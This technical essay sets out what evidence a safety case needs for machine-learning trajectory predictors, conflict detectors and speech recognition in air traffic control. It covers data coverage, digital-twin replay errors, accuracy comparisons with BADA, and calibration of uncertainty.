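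Checking that values are within their limits is easy, but Kaakai and colleagues describe two kinds of problem it misses. An "inlier" is an error that falls inside the domain, such as a wind of 30 metres per second recorded as 30 knots. A "novelty" is a case that meets every stated limit but doesn't belong, because the list of parameters is incomplete. For example, a 737 diverting with a sick passenger might stay within all the limits above but descend much earlier than usual. If such flights matter, the developers should add a parameter for whether the aircraft is diverting.

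The minimum rate of 500 feet per minute in the example comes from Bluebird, which trains its descent model only on aircraft that meet this UK rule. But aircraft that break the rule are still in the controller's sector, so an operational case would have to cover how the tool handles them.

### Counting cells

A stated domain may still contain large regions without any data. To find them, EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals, so that the whole domain becomes a grid of boxes called hypercubes, and counting the data points in each one. With *k* features and *b* intervals for each, the number of cells is

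$$N = b^k.$$

Suppose a team has 27,000 flights, roughly the average for each type in the climb study, and divides every feature into ten intervals. Each flight counts once. If the flights fall into cells at random, the proportion of empty cells is about $e^{-27{,}000/N}$:

| Features | Cells | Average flights per cell | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 270 | Almost none |
| 3 | 1,000 | 27 | Almost none |
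| 4 | 10,000 | 2.7 | 7% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.27 | 76% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.027 | 97% |

EUROCONTROL's model uses ten features. Dividing each into ten intervals would give 10 billion cells, and the model's 370 million samples could fill at most 3.7% of them. Real flights would fill even fewer because they cluster around common levels and speeds. The engineers instead argue that their data are complete because they cover almost three years and come from a database that thousands of people use every day. That is a good reason to trust the records, but it doesn't show that they cover every condition in the domain.

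The engineers also chose their test set at random. If they drew individual samples instead of whole flights, the test set would contain samples from the same climbs as the training set. The two sets could then meet EASA's requirement that they share no data points and still be far from independent.

A cell may be empty because the combination is physically impossible, because it is rare, or because the team collected its data in the wrong months. An expert can usually identify the impossible combinations so that the team can remove them from the domain. Nobody has tested the predictor in the remaining empty cells, though it may still work there. Keane and colleagues expect the physics in BADA to reduce some errors on unfamiliar inputs, which is plausible, but a safety claim that includes one of these cells depends on that argument alone.

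How much this matters depends on how much future traffic will fall into the empty cells. A standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of cells that contain exactly one flight, *N*₁, and the total number of flights, *n*:

$$\hat q = \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If 540 of the 27,000 flights are alone in their cells, about 2% of new flights will fall into cells that are now empty. Suppose the same is true of encounters, and a conflict tool is allowed to miss at most 1 in 10,000. A tool that missed 1 in 200 of the encounters in empty cells would reach that limit even if it caught every other encounter. The provider could collect more data, or narrow the domain and fall back to BADA outside it. The 2% estimate assumes that new flights come from the same traffic as the old ones, so a team with only summer data can't use it for winter.

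A cell with data may also be poorly tested. If the predictor makes no large errors on 30 independent flights in a cell, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the predictor's rate of large errors there is below about 10%. Defining cells with wider intervals puts more flights in each one, but it can hide a problem that affects only part of a cell.

EASA also asks whether the data are representative, meaning that conditions occur in the same proportions as in service. A team that collected 100 flights for every possible cell would have complete data, but strong winds would be far too common, so the average error in these data would differ from the average error in service.

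### Drawing hulls around clusters

A grid covers many combinations that never occur. Keane and colleagues suggest grouping the data into clusters and describing each one by its convex hull. With two features, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. In general, a new point *x* is inside the hull of the recorded points *x*₁ to *xₙ* if it is a weighted average of them:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i=1.$$

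Only the outermost points affect the hull, so the software doesn't have to search tens of millions of records each time. This would be useful in live operation, where the twin could warn an AI agent that an aircraft had left the domain.

Using several hulls instead of one can avoid treating conditions as covered when the data include no flights in them. Suppose all the recorded flights had either a headwind or a tailwind of 40 to 80 knots. A single hull around them would include calm air, but two hulls, one for headwinds and one for tailwinds, would exclude it. Each hull may still contain gaps, and one bad data point can greatly enlarge it. With many features, nearly every new flight may fall outside the hulls. The team can first combine the features into a smaller number, but two flights that differ only in the discarded information will then look identical. Keane and colleagues therefore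 require that the team can reconstruct the original features with only a small error.

### Replay as a test of the twin

Under P3, the team has to show that the twin correctly turns the curated data into virtual sectors, aircraft and weather. This part is ordinary software, but it includes approximations. For example, the twin takes the wind at any location from the nearest point in the weather data, so the wind on a simulated aircraft can change suddenly halfway between two points.

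Under P4, the team replays recorded traffic and compares the replay with the curated data. The twin moves the aircraft along their recorded tracks, so the trajectory predictor can't cause any difference. The team first checks that the replay runs without crashing and that no aircraft are missing. A missing aircraft has no position error, so the average error could look excellent even with aircraft missing. Keane and colleagues then propose several measurements but give no results for them.

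Initial-position error is the distance between an aircraft's first position in the replay and its position in the curated data. The predictor starts from the replay, so this error carries over into the prediction.

Wind error is harder to measure. The replay takes each aircraft's ground speed from the data and uses the wind to calculate its airspeed. Suppose a 737 at flight level 360 has a ground speed of 500 knots and a tailwind of 60 knots, but the weather data give 50. The twin calculates a true airspeed of 450 knots instead of 440. The difference is about 6 knots in calibrated airspeed, which is close to what the crew see on their instruments. The team can find this difference by comparing the result with the airspeed that the aircraft reported, but an instrument error or an unusual air temperature could produce the same difference.

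An attribute mismatch means the twin has wrong information about an aircraft, such as its planned route. The replay may look fine because it follows the radar, but the predictor will send the aircraft the wrong way as soon as it takes over.

A clearance error means the twin has misrepresented an instruction. One check compares the last level a controller assigned with the level the crew selected on their autopilot, a value many aircraft transmit. If the clearance was to flight level 240 and the crew selected 250, either the crew misheard or the record is wrong. The twin also can't yet represent holding patterns or conditional clearances, such as an instruction to reach 220 knots 12 miles before a waypoint.

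The six-second steps add a timing error. If the twin moved each radar report to the next step, a cruising 737 could be up to 0.75 nautical miles from its recorded position. To measure the real effect, the team draws straight lines between replayed positions. This adds little error, because even in a turn at 450 knots with 25 degrees of bank, the aircraft would be only about 20 metres from the line.

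### Which errors remain

The team can remove many of these errors by separating shared callsigns, loading the right sector map, adding the missing clearances to the software and using shorter time steps, although shorter steps would slow the simulation. It can't remove the wind error, because nobody measured the wind everywhere along the route. The tracker's position error and any undetected wrong clearance labels will also remain. Keane and colleagues say the team should record such errors and include them in the uncertainty of the predictions.

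They suggest interval arithmetic as one way to do this. If the wind estimate is wrong by at most 10 knots, the predicted aircraft could be up to 1.7 nautical miles too far forward or back after ten minutes. If its starting position is also uncertain by 0.75 nautical miles, the total error could reach 2.4 nautical miles, nearly half the separation minimum. Adding the worst cases is cautious, since the errors will often partly cancel, but it doesn't require the team to know how the errors are related.

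The team also has to avoid counting the same error twice. If it calculated the airspeeds in the training data from ground speed and wind, the variation that the predictor learned already includes errors in the wind data. Adding a wind interval would then make the range of predictions too wide. Keane and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods only where they cover independent sources of uncertainty.

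### What past traffic cannot show

Even 20 million flights include few examples of any particular emergency, and the Bluebird team wants to leave emergencies out of its real-world data. That is sensible for a model of normal descents, but it leaves the case with no evidence about aircraft in difficulty. The training college's exercises include events such as radio failures, and developers can simulate others. These exercises and simulations can show how an AI agent responds to an emergency somebody has thought of, but not how often such emergencies happen.

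Past traffic also becomes less relevant when procedures change. If NATS redesigns a sector, the new sector has no recorded flights on its first day. A longer period of data doesn't always help. EUROCONTROL's records for its model run from January 2018 to September 2020, so the last few months come from the pandemic, when traffic was much lower and controllers had less reason to interrupt a climb or descent.

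A more basic limitation is that controllers had already acted on the traffic in the recordings. Suppose 1,000 pairs of aircraft would have lost separation without intervention, and controllers prevented all but one of these losses. A developer who labels the pairs by what happened next would label one as a conflict and 999 as safe. A conflict detector trained on these labels would learn to ignore the situations it is supposed to find. The developer could instead use a trajectory predictor to estimate where each pair would have gone without the controller's instruction, but any errors in its predictions would become errors in the labels.

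Controllers' choices affect the predictor too. They are more likely to let a 737 descend without interruption when there is little traffic below, so the long, smooth descents in the data come disproportionately from quiet periods. The recordings also show crews' responses only to clearances that controllers chose to give. An AI agent that learns by trial and error may turn an aircraft or stop its descent where a controller never would, and the archive may contain no similar flight to check the twin's prediction against.

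## Evidence that predictions are accurate

Once a team has trustworthy recordings, it can compare a predictor's output with what real aircraft did next. In the Bluebird case, this comparison falls under property claim P7, that the mean predictions match real-world data well enough.

### Measuring the error

Suppose a 737 is descending on a course due east at 450 knots. In two minutes it will be 15 nautical miles further east, at flight level 300. A predictor instead puts it 14.4 nautical miles to the east and 0.3 to the north, at flight level 292. Keane and colleagues divide such an error into three parts:

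- Along-track error is the distance ahead of or behind the true position, measured along the aircraft's heading. Here it is 0.6 nautical miles. An incorrect ground speed is one possible cause, and a prediction of 432 knots would produce exactly this error.
- Cross-track error is the distance to one side, here 0.3 nautical miles. It may mean that the predictor has the wrong route.
- Vertical error is the difference in level, here 800 feet. The predictor may have started the descent too early.

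The look-ahead time is how far into the future the prediction reaches, two minutes in this example. An error figure means little without the look-ahead time, because almost any predictor is accurate six seconds ahead.

To summarise many predictions, engineers often use the mean absolute error, which ignores whether each error is too high or too low:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat y_i-y_i\right|.$$

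Here *ŷᵢ* is the predicted value and *yᵢ* is the true value. If four vertical errors are +300, −300, +500 and −500 feet, their ordinary average is zero, but their mean absolute error is 400 feet. Errors of 100, 100, 100 and 1,300 feet also have a mean absolute error of 400 feet, although the largest exceeds the vertical separation minimum.

### The physics in Bluebird's predictor

Bluebird's predictor can generate many possible trajectories for a flight, or run in a "mean mode" that gives just one. Controllers or AI agents could use the mean mode in place of BADA. It keeps BADA's equation for the rate of climb or descent:

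$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\frac{T-\Delta T}{T}\left[\frac{(T_{HR}-D)\,V_{TAS}}{m g_0}\right]f(M).$$

*T*<sub>HR</sub> is thrust, *D* is drag, *V*<sub>TAS</sub> is true airspeed, *m* is mass and *g*₀ is the acceleration due to gravity. The part in square brackets is the rate at which the aircraft gains or loses energy, expressed as a change in height. The factor *f*(*M*), which depends on the Mach number, determines how much of this energy changes height and how much changes speed. The first factor adjusts for air that is warmer or colder than the standard temperature *T*.

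A 65-tonne 737 flying at 220 metres per second, with 36 kilonewtons of drag and 6 kilonewtons of thrust (the forces are invented), descends at about 2,040 feet per minute if the temperature factor and *f*(*M*) are both 1. If the predictor overestimates the drag by 10%, it predicts a descent of about 2,280 feet per minute, and after two minutes the predicted altitude is nearly 500 feet too low.

The Bluebird team replaces BADA's drag and calibrated airspeed with curves fitted to recorded descents of each aircraft type:

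$$D(h)=\mu_D(h)+\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i(h),\qquad V_{CAS}(h)=\mu_V(h)+\sum_j\beta_j\psi_j(h).$$

The *μ* terms are the average drag and airspeed at altitude *h*. The *φ* and *ψ* terms are common ways flights deviate from these averages, and the weights *α* and *β* set how strongly a flight follows each pattern. Mean mode sets all the weights to zero, leaving only the averages. For climbs, the team corrects thrust instead of drag.

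Radar does not measure drag, so the team calculates it by rearranging the equation and using the aircraft's reported speed and descent rate. The calculation assumes a standard mass, because nobody outside the airline knows the real one, so the learned drag also includes the effect of any error in mass. *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data* found signs of the same effect in climbs, where the fitted thrust seemed to compensate for wrong speeds or masses in BADA. Including these errors does no harm while the traffic stays the same. But if airlines began to fly with fuller cabins, the learned curve could become wrong even though the aircraft's aerodynamics had not changed.

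*Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2025) keeps the physics because purely learned models cannot guarantee a plausible trajectory, especially on inputs unlike their training data. Such a model might, for example, make an aircraft climb in the middle of a descent. The energy equation keeps speed and descent rate consistent with each other. Keeping all of BADA and adjusting only the mass would be simpler and works well for climbs. It is not enough for descents, because those of real 737s vary more than BADA's do between its lightest and heaviest aircraft. Much of the variation comes from airline and airspace procedures, which have little to do with mass.

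### One week of descending 737s

Pepper and colleagues tested the mean mode on a week of recorded traffic starting on 1 July 2019. They gave the twin the recorded positions, levels, clearances and routes, and simulated the traffic once with the mean mode and once with BADA. They then compared both simulations with what the aircraft went on to do. The mean absolute errors for descending 737-800s were:

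| Quantity | Mean mode | BADA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed | 16.77 knots | 22.95 knots | 27% |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute | 44% |

Both improvements are substantial, but neither row measures position error. Keane and colleagues intend to support P7 with along-track, cross-track and vertical errors, but Pepper and colleagues don't report these errors for the test week or state the look-ahead.

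The test week also falls within the predictor's training period, and the two papers do not make clear whether the team kept that week out of the training data. Keane and colleagues report using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. If the team split the data at random, about four-fifths of the suitable descents in the test week went into training. Pepper and colleagues say that the data for a different test, on the spread of trajectories, were held out, but they do not say this about the test week.

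Any overlap probably makes the mean mode look only slightly more accurate than it is. Hodgkin and colleagues had 41,011 descents by 737-800s, of which about 33,000 would have been used for training, and no single flight can change an average of that many by much. An average curve also can't memorise individual flights, as a large neural network could. The shared season is a bigger concern, and only a test on another season's traffic would address it.

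Hodgkin and colleagues report much smaller airspeed errors, below 1 knot on average across 13 aircraft types. This does not contradict the 16.77 knots, which came from comparing predictions with the test week's recorded traffic. Hodgkin and colleagues seem to have compared the average of their simulated descents with the average of the real ones, so fast and slow flights cancelled out.

The difference matters for 737-800s because the distribution of their airspeeds has two peaks at the level where crews typically switch from holding a constant Mach number to holding a constant airspeed. Suppose half the crews fly at 250 knots and half at 290. A predictor that always gives 270 knots has the right average but is wrong by 20 knots on every flight. More data would not help, because the predictor needs an input that distinguishes the two groups of flights.

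One remedy is to adjust the prediction to the individual aircraft as radar data arrive. Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, propose a way to do this with an imitation of BADA that runs 6.7 times faster on average. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (2026) instead bases the learned corrections for climbing aircraft on the weather.

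### What beating BADA proves

The published test meets P7's minimum standard of beating BADA for both quantities. Keane and colleagues also want the improvement to be statistically significant, but Pepper and colleagues give no measure of this. The 44% reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test used a whole week of flights by the most common aircraft type. However, flights on the same day are not independent, so the team should calculate the uncertainty by day rather than by flight.

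The result is good evidence that fitting the model to local traffic helps. This is not surprising, because BADA has to work anywhere in the world and assumes generic airline procedures. A harder test would compare the model with a simple table of the average speed and descent rate of 737s at each level over England. If the table did as well as the mean mode, the developers would have little reason to prefer the more complicated model for this purpose, though they might still want it for unfamiliar conditions.

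An average improvement can also hide flights on which the new predictor is worse. Suppose that in 100 descents it reduces the error by 500 feet per minute on 95 flights and increases it by 1,000 on the other five. The average error still falls by 425 feet per minute. If all five flights belong to one airline using one arrival route, controllers on that route would be better off with BADA. The Bluebird test ran both predictors on the same traffic, so the team could count how often the mean mode did worse than BADA and look for a pattern.

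Nor does beating BADA show that an average error of 566 feet per minute is small enough for a given use.

### Other aircraft and other phases of flight

Pepper and colleagues chose descending 737-800s because the type is the most common in the airspace and descent is the hardest phase to predict. Good results there are encouraging for other flights, but rarer aircraft have less training data. Hodgkin and colleagues had only 257 descents by the Beechcraft King Air 200, a small turboprop, so a 20% test set would contain about 51. They report these errors in the average at the level where the speed rule changes:

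| Aircraft and quantity | BADA | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 737-800, airspeed | 27.0 knots | 0.8 knots |
| 737-800, rate of descent | 280 feet per minute | 30 feet per minute |
| King Air 200, airspeed | 25.8 knots | 1.3 knots |
| King Air 200, rate of descent | 134 feet per minute | 98 feet per minute |

The figures for the learned model come from its simplest version, which uses a Gaussian distribution, as the twin does. Its error in descent rate is almost nine-tenths lower than BADA's for the 737 but only about a quarter lower for the King Air. Turboprops can also fly differently from jets. Many of the Dash 8s in the data descended at one steady rate and then at a steeper one, and the model smoothed this into a curve. A controller relying on the curve could be wrong about the aircraft's level around the change, even if the predicted time for the whole descent was right.

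Keane and colleagues accept that a good overall average is not enough, so they plan separate claims for different manoeuvres, clearances, routes and aircraft types. A safety case should also report the largest errors in each group, or at least the Value at Risk (the error that, say, 99.9% of predictions stay within). For a small group, such as 51 King Airs, the team may have to admit that it cannot estimate the 99.9% figure, because the sample is too small to show how large the error would be on the worst descent in a thousand.

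### Accuracy far enough ahead

An error in the descent rate accumulates. This table shows the vertical error that would build up if a predictor's rate were wrong by a constant amount, equal to the average error of the mean mode or of BADA:

| Look-ahead | Mean mode | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 57 feet | 101 feet |
| 1 minute | 566 feet | 1,009 feet |
| 2 minutes | 1,132 feet | 2,018 feet |
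| 5 minutes | 2,830 feet | 5,046 feet |

Real errors vary during a descent and partly cancel, so the true vertical errors are probably smaller than those in the table. But the table still shows why a predictor has to be tested at the look-ahead time at which it will be used. Both predictors look excellent six seconds ahead, but at two minutes an error of this kind could make either one place an aircraft on the wrong side of another aircraft's level.

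Airspeed errors accumulate in the same way. At flight level 360, an error of 16.77 knots in calibrated airspeed is about 26 knots of true airspeed, which produces a position error of nearly 0.9 nautical miles after two minutes.

Keane and colleagues propose testing predictions over six seconds and over the time from one clearance to the next. After each interval, they reset the simulated aircraft to its recorded state. The six-second test is useful for finding faults, since at most one clearance can affect it, but it provides little evidence about conflict detection. The time between clearances is more realistic but varies in length. When a busy controller gives an aircraft frequent instructions, the predictions are short and therefore easy, and these could dominate the average.

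A developer of a conflict detector should report errors at fixed look-aheads, such as two, five and ten minutes. These errors are hard to measure with recorded traffic because controllers intervene during the look-ahead period. If the developer leaves out flights that received a new clearance during the ten minutes, the remaining flights come mostly from quiet periods. If the predictor receives the later clearances, it has information that a live tool would not have had. Reporting both results would at least show how much the choice of method affects the measured error.

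### Two examples from EASA

The annexes to EASA's concept paper contain two ATM use cases, both based on EUROCONTROL tools. One is the neural network that estimates climb and descent rates. It is meant to improve the flight profiles in EUROCONTROL's traffic-flow system, which computes roughly 300 million trajectories a day.

EASA's learning assurance calls for tests of both the trained model and the software that will run in service. EUROCONTROL compared the network with BADA on the test set and found that its predicted climb rates were much less scattered around the real ones. It then replayed three past days through the wider system:

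| Day | Within the period of the model's data? | Reduction in average | Reduction in maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | Yes | 5.54% | 10.71% |
| 10 August 2020 | Yes | 6.06% | 10.98% |
| 18 December 2020 | No | 4.60% | 8.48% |

The concept paper does not define the quantity that fell. Replaying whole days is still valuable, because a better climb-rate prediction is useful only if it improves the result people rely on. The improvement was smallest on the one day outside the period covered by the model's data. One day is too few to establish a pattern, but a regulator could reasonably ask for more such days.

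Evidence on robustness is missing. EUROCONTROL still had to investigate how the model would respond to an airport or aircraft type that was not in its training data. If a prediction fails a plausibility check, the system can fall back on BADA.

The safety argument also relies on EUROCONTROL's doubtful assumption that the model cannot make wrong predictions for several flights in succession. EUROCONTROL reasons that testing would have found any design fault that caused them. But a learned model's errors are repeatable, so if it mispredicts one airline's climbs from one airport, it may do so for every such departure that morning.

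The other use case, the spacing of aircraft on final approach, has much stricter evidence. Controllers traditionally keep a fixed distance between aircraft, but a strong headwind slows them over the ground, so the same distance takes longer to fly and fewer aircraft can land. EUROCONTROL's tool uses machine learning to calculate a shorter distance that preserves the time between aircraft, and marks it on the controller's display.

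The old distance rule's time gaps in light winds are the baseline. Suppose 50% of those gaps are below 94 seconds, 10% are below 86 and 1% are below 80 (invented figures). When aircraft fly exactly at the distance the new tool shows, the percentage of gaps below each of these times must be no higher. The limits at 86 and 80 seconds prevent the tool from achieving a good average by allowing more dangerously short gaps.

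The tool has to meet these limits on the whole test set and on parts of it, divided by features such as wind, wake category and common aircraft types. Developers must also investigate the most extreme results. Where the data do not show with enough confidence that the model meets the limits, for example for a particular airline, the tool uses a more cautious calculation without machine learning, which reduces landing capacity but not safety.

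This example is a better template for a safety case than a comparison of averages, though it is unfinished. One requirement is that the model's results agree statistically with those of a physics-based model, but a note in brackets reads "the real criteria should be defined here". Also, a limit of 1% controls fairly common short gaps, not the very rare ones that might cause an accident.

### Conflict detection when conflicts are rare

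A conflict detector gives a yes-or-no answer, so its developers count missed conflicts and false alarms. Suppose a detector examines a million pairs of aircraft, 100 of which are in conflict, and it detects 99% of the conflicts and raises a false alarm for 1% of the other pairs.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 99 | 1 |
| No conflict | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the tool's 10,098 alerts, just under 1%, are for real conflicts. A controller would soon learn that nearly every alert was false. The tool still classifies 99% of aircraft pairs correctly, but a tool that never raised an alert would be right for 99.99% of them and miss every conflict.

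Overall accuracy is therefore useless here. Developers should report recall (the proportion of real conflicts that the tool detects) and precision (the proportion of alerts that are real). If recall stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alerts to be real.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which aircraft pairs the developers count. If they add nine million pairs on opposite sides of the country, the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the controller still gets 9,999 false alarms. The number of false alarms per hour at one controller's position is harder to manipulate and easier for controllers to judge.

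Errors in a trajectory predictor can cause both missed conflicts and false alarms. Suppose the tool raises an alert when it predicts a vertical gap of less than 1,000 feet between two aircraft that will pass within 5 nautical miles. If it overestimates the gap by 500 feet, it misses a pair that will pass 600 feet apart, and if it underestimates the gap by the same amount, it raises an alert for a pair that will pass 1,400 feet apart. Developers can reduce misses by raising the threshold to 1,500 feet, but this adds false alarms. They should report both rates at the threshold that controllers will use, with enough warning time for them to act.

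### Speech recognition

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

*S* is the number of words that the software replaces with others, *D* the number it leaves out, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number of words the speaker said. This measure treats all words as equally important, but some words matter more than others in air traffic control.

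Word error rate does not measure whether a transcription error changes the meaning of a clearance. In the ten-word clearance "Speedbird four two one, descend flight level two four zero", any single wrong or missing word gives a rate of 10%. If the software omits "flight", the meaning is still clear. If it writes "two five zero", the clearance has the wrong level, and if it writes "four two nine", the system may record the clearance against another aircraft.

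Even a low word error rate can leave many clearances wrong. The callsign and level in this example contain seven critical words. If the software gets each word wrong independently 1% of the time, it gets all seven right with probability 0.99⁷, or about 93%, so about 7% of clearances would have a wrong callsign or level. Real errors tend to cluster in noisy transmissions, which would lower this proportion, but only a direct count of the clearances with errors can establish it.

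*ATCCaps* (2026) presents a speech dataset designed around callsigns, one of the critical parts of a message, and cites earlier work that used surveillance data to help recognise them. Surveillance data shows which aircraft are nearby, so the software can reject a callsign that none of them has. This check cannot catch a confusion between "four two one" and "four two nine" when both are in the sector, so developers should test pairs of similar callsigns separately. They should also separate their results by accent, the subject of *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025).

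*SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to monitor pilots' readbacks. Like a conflict detector, such a monitor can produce more false alerts than real ones when the events it is meant to detect are rare. If 1 readback in 200 contains an error, and the monitor catches 95% of the errors but wrongly flags 2% of correct readbacks, only about one alert in five will correspond to a real error.

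## Evidence that stated uncertainty is right

The mean mode of Bluebird's predictor gives one trajectory for each flight, and the real aircraft will almost never follow it exactly. A controller or an AI agent also needs a range of likely positions to decide whether two aircraft will stay apart. Under property claim P8, the Bluebird team has to show that the probabilistic version of its predictor gets these ranges right.

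### Variation in the world and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty is aleatory when it comes from variation that nobody could remove by learning more beforehand, and epistemic when better information could reduce it. Uncertainty about the mass of a particular 737 is epistemic, because the airline could supply the figure. Uncertainty about how long a crew will take to respond to a clearance is mostly aleatory, since the same pilots may take five seconds on one occasion and fifteen on another, though an airline's procedures may explain part of the delay. Uncertainty about wind is a mixture, because reports from aircraft ahead can correct a poor forecast but nobody can predict each gust.

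A predictor that receives only the aircraft type cannot distinguish the effect of an unknown mass from random variation. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* reports that, in a sample of 50 climbs by 737-800s, the time to reach flight level 300 had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds. BADA's single predicted climb lasted about 499 seconds. Giving the paper's models more information about each flight, including the weather and the airline, improved the forecasts by 20% across six measures, compared with a model that ignored this context.

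One of their models combines eight neural networks, trained from different starting points. If network *k* predicts an average *μₖ* with standard deviation *σₖ*, the combined variance of *K* networks is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of their averages. Suppose each network gives a climb time with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and their averages differ from one another with a standard deviation of 15. The total is then 25 seconds. More training flights should reduce the 15 seconds of disagreement, but only better inputs, such as the aircraft's mass, can reduce the 20. The split is a rough guide, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

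Tracking the aircraft during the flight also improves predictions. In their paper on a fast imitation of BADA, Pepper and colleagues use a particle filter, which starts with many candidate models taken from past flights. At each radar update, the filter uses every candidate to predict the aircraft's height and speed, gives more weight to those close to the measured values, and soon drops those that keep missing. The resulting estimates of the time to the top of climb and the bottom of descent were 46.3% and 64.7% better than those of the best alternative tested. Much of the uncertainty at the start of a climb or descent must therefore have come from not knowing enough about the individual flight.

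### How the twin generates many descents

Mean mode sets the weights on the predictor's learned drag and airspeed patterns to zero. In probabilistic mode, the predictor draws them at random from a distribution that the team fitted to recorded flights of the same aircraft type:

$$(\alpha,\beta)\sim p(\alpha,\beta).$$

The descent model for the 737-800 has 13 weights for drag and two for airspeed. If one of the airspeed patterns adds the same amount at every level, a large positive weight represents a crew that flies fast throughout the descent, and a negative weight represents a slow crew. The predictor solves BADA's energy equation for each sampled pair of drag and airspeed curves to get a trajectory. The digital twin draws the weights when it creates an aircraft, so a slow aircraft stays slow throughout its descent.

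The published descriptions of the distribution differ. Keane and colleagues say the twin uses a single multivariate Gaussian, the normal distribution extended to several related quantities, but Pepper and colleagues describe a mixture of Gaussians, which can represent several distinct groups of flights. Both papers give distances that match those Hodgkin and colleagues report for the single Gaussian, so the published evidence is probably for that version. The assurance case should establish which version the evidence covers, since a test of one doesn't support a claim about the other.

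Some design choices make the simulated flights less varied than real ones. Hodgkin and colleagues keep only enough patterns to explain 80% of the variance in the recorded curves. That could make the standard deviation of the simulated curves up to 11% too small on average, because √0.8 is about 0.89, although some of the discarded variation is noise in the radar data. Their method also rejects any sample whose drag or airspeed falls below 95% of the lowest recorded value at that level or above 105% of the highest. This prevents absurd descents, but it also stops the predictor from simulating an aircraft that performs much differently from every aircraft in its data, which a safety case may need it to do.

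The sampled weights represent unknown mass and airline procedures, but they do not cover pilot delay or wind. Hodgkin and colleagues removed the start and end of each descent from their data, so the time a crew takes to respond is missing. They also compared airspeeds, which do not show how far the wind carries the aircraft. Pepper and colleagues describe how the twin handles these separately, with a simulated pilot that delays its response to clearances and a "true" wind that is withheld from AI agents, which see only a forecast. Neither their paper nor the one by Keane and colleagues compares the simulated delays or forecast errors with real ones, so those parts of P8 still need evidence.

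### Comparing simulated descents with real ones

The team's published evidence for P8 compares large sets of simulated and real descents. Let *F*(*x*) be the proportion of real flights with a value of at most *x*, such as a descent time of at most 600 seconds, and let *G*(*x*) be the same proportion for simulated flights. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two:

$$D_{KS}=\max_x\left|F(x)-G(x)\right|.$$

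It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps over all values:

$$W=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left|F(x)-G(x)\right|dx.$$

It has the same units as the quantity itself. Keane and colleagues report these distances for descending 737-800s, above and below the level where crews switch from Mach number to airspeed:

| Quantity | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
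|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed, above | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Calibrated airspeed, below | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent, above | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent, below | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to bottom of descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

The 0.158 means that at some point, the proportion of finished descents differs by 15.8 percentage points between the simulation and reality. For example, when half of the real 737s have finished descending, perhaps only 34% of the simulated ones have. The 31.8 seconds means that the simulated descent times would have to change by about half a minute on average to match the real ones. At 2,000 feet per minute, a 737 descends about 1,060 feet in that time, slightly more than the vertical separation minimum. The 31.8 seconds is a difference between two groups of flights, so it is not the error to expect in a forecast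 for one aircraft.

Part of the mismatch comes from the average descent time rather than the variation around it. Hodgkin and colleagues report that the model's average is wrong by 28.3 seconds. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their averages, so correcting the model's average might improve the result considerably.

The KS and Wasserstein distances can both be small even when the simulation is badly wrong about rare flights. Leaving out the slowest 1% of descents would add at most 0.01 to the KS distance. If the times for 1 flight in 1,000 had to shift by 300 seconds to make the distributions match, the Wasserstein distance would grow by only 0.3 seconds. The KS distance also measures only the largest difference in the share of flights below any one value, not how far apart the values are.

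Hodgkin and colleagues noticed that several real 737s descended slowly at first and then at a normal rate, which none of their models reproduced. If a controller has cleared a 737 to descend beneath crossing traffic, a slow start could leave it at the other aircraft's level. The same paper shows why a lower Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance doesn't always mean a safer model. A normalising flow, which uses neural networks to reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one, reduced the KS distance for descent time from 0.158 to 0.0765, but the single Gaussian reproduced the longest descents better.

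### Judging a distance without a pass mark

Keane and colleagues set no threshold for these distances, and Pepper and colleagues call them "difficult to interpret". Statistics can at least show how large a distance could arise by chance. If *n* real and *m* simulated flights came from the same distribution, the KS distance between them would, in about 95% of cases, be below

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}.$$

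Hodgkin and colleagues simulated 10,000 descents for each aircraft type. Their test set contained about 8,200 real descents by 737-800s, but they compared descent times only for those that covered the full range of levels. Even if only 2,000 did, chance would rarely produce a distance above 0.03, so the observed distance of 0.158 reflects a real difference between the model and the traffic.

The King Air 200's lower KS distance for descent time, 0.087, is not evidence that its model is better than the 737 model. The King Air test set had about 50 flights, and with so few, even a perfect model could easily have a KS distance of 0.19. A single threshold for all aircraft types would favour rare types if it were loose enough to allow for small samples, and a stricter one would fail good models.

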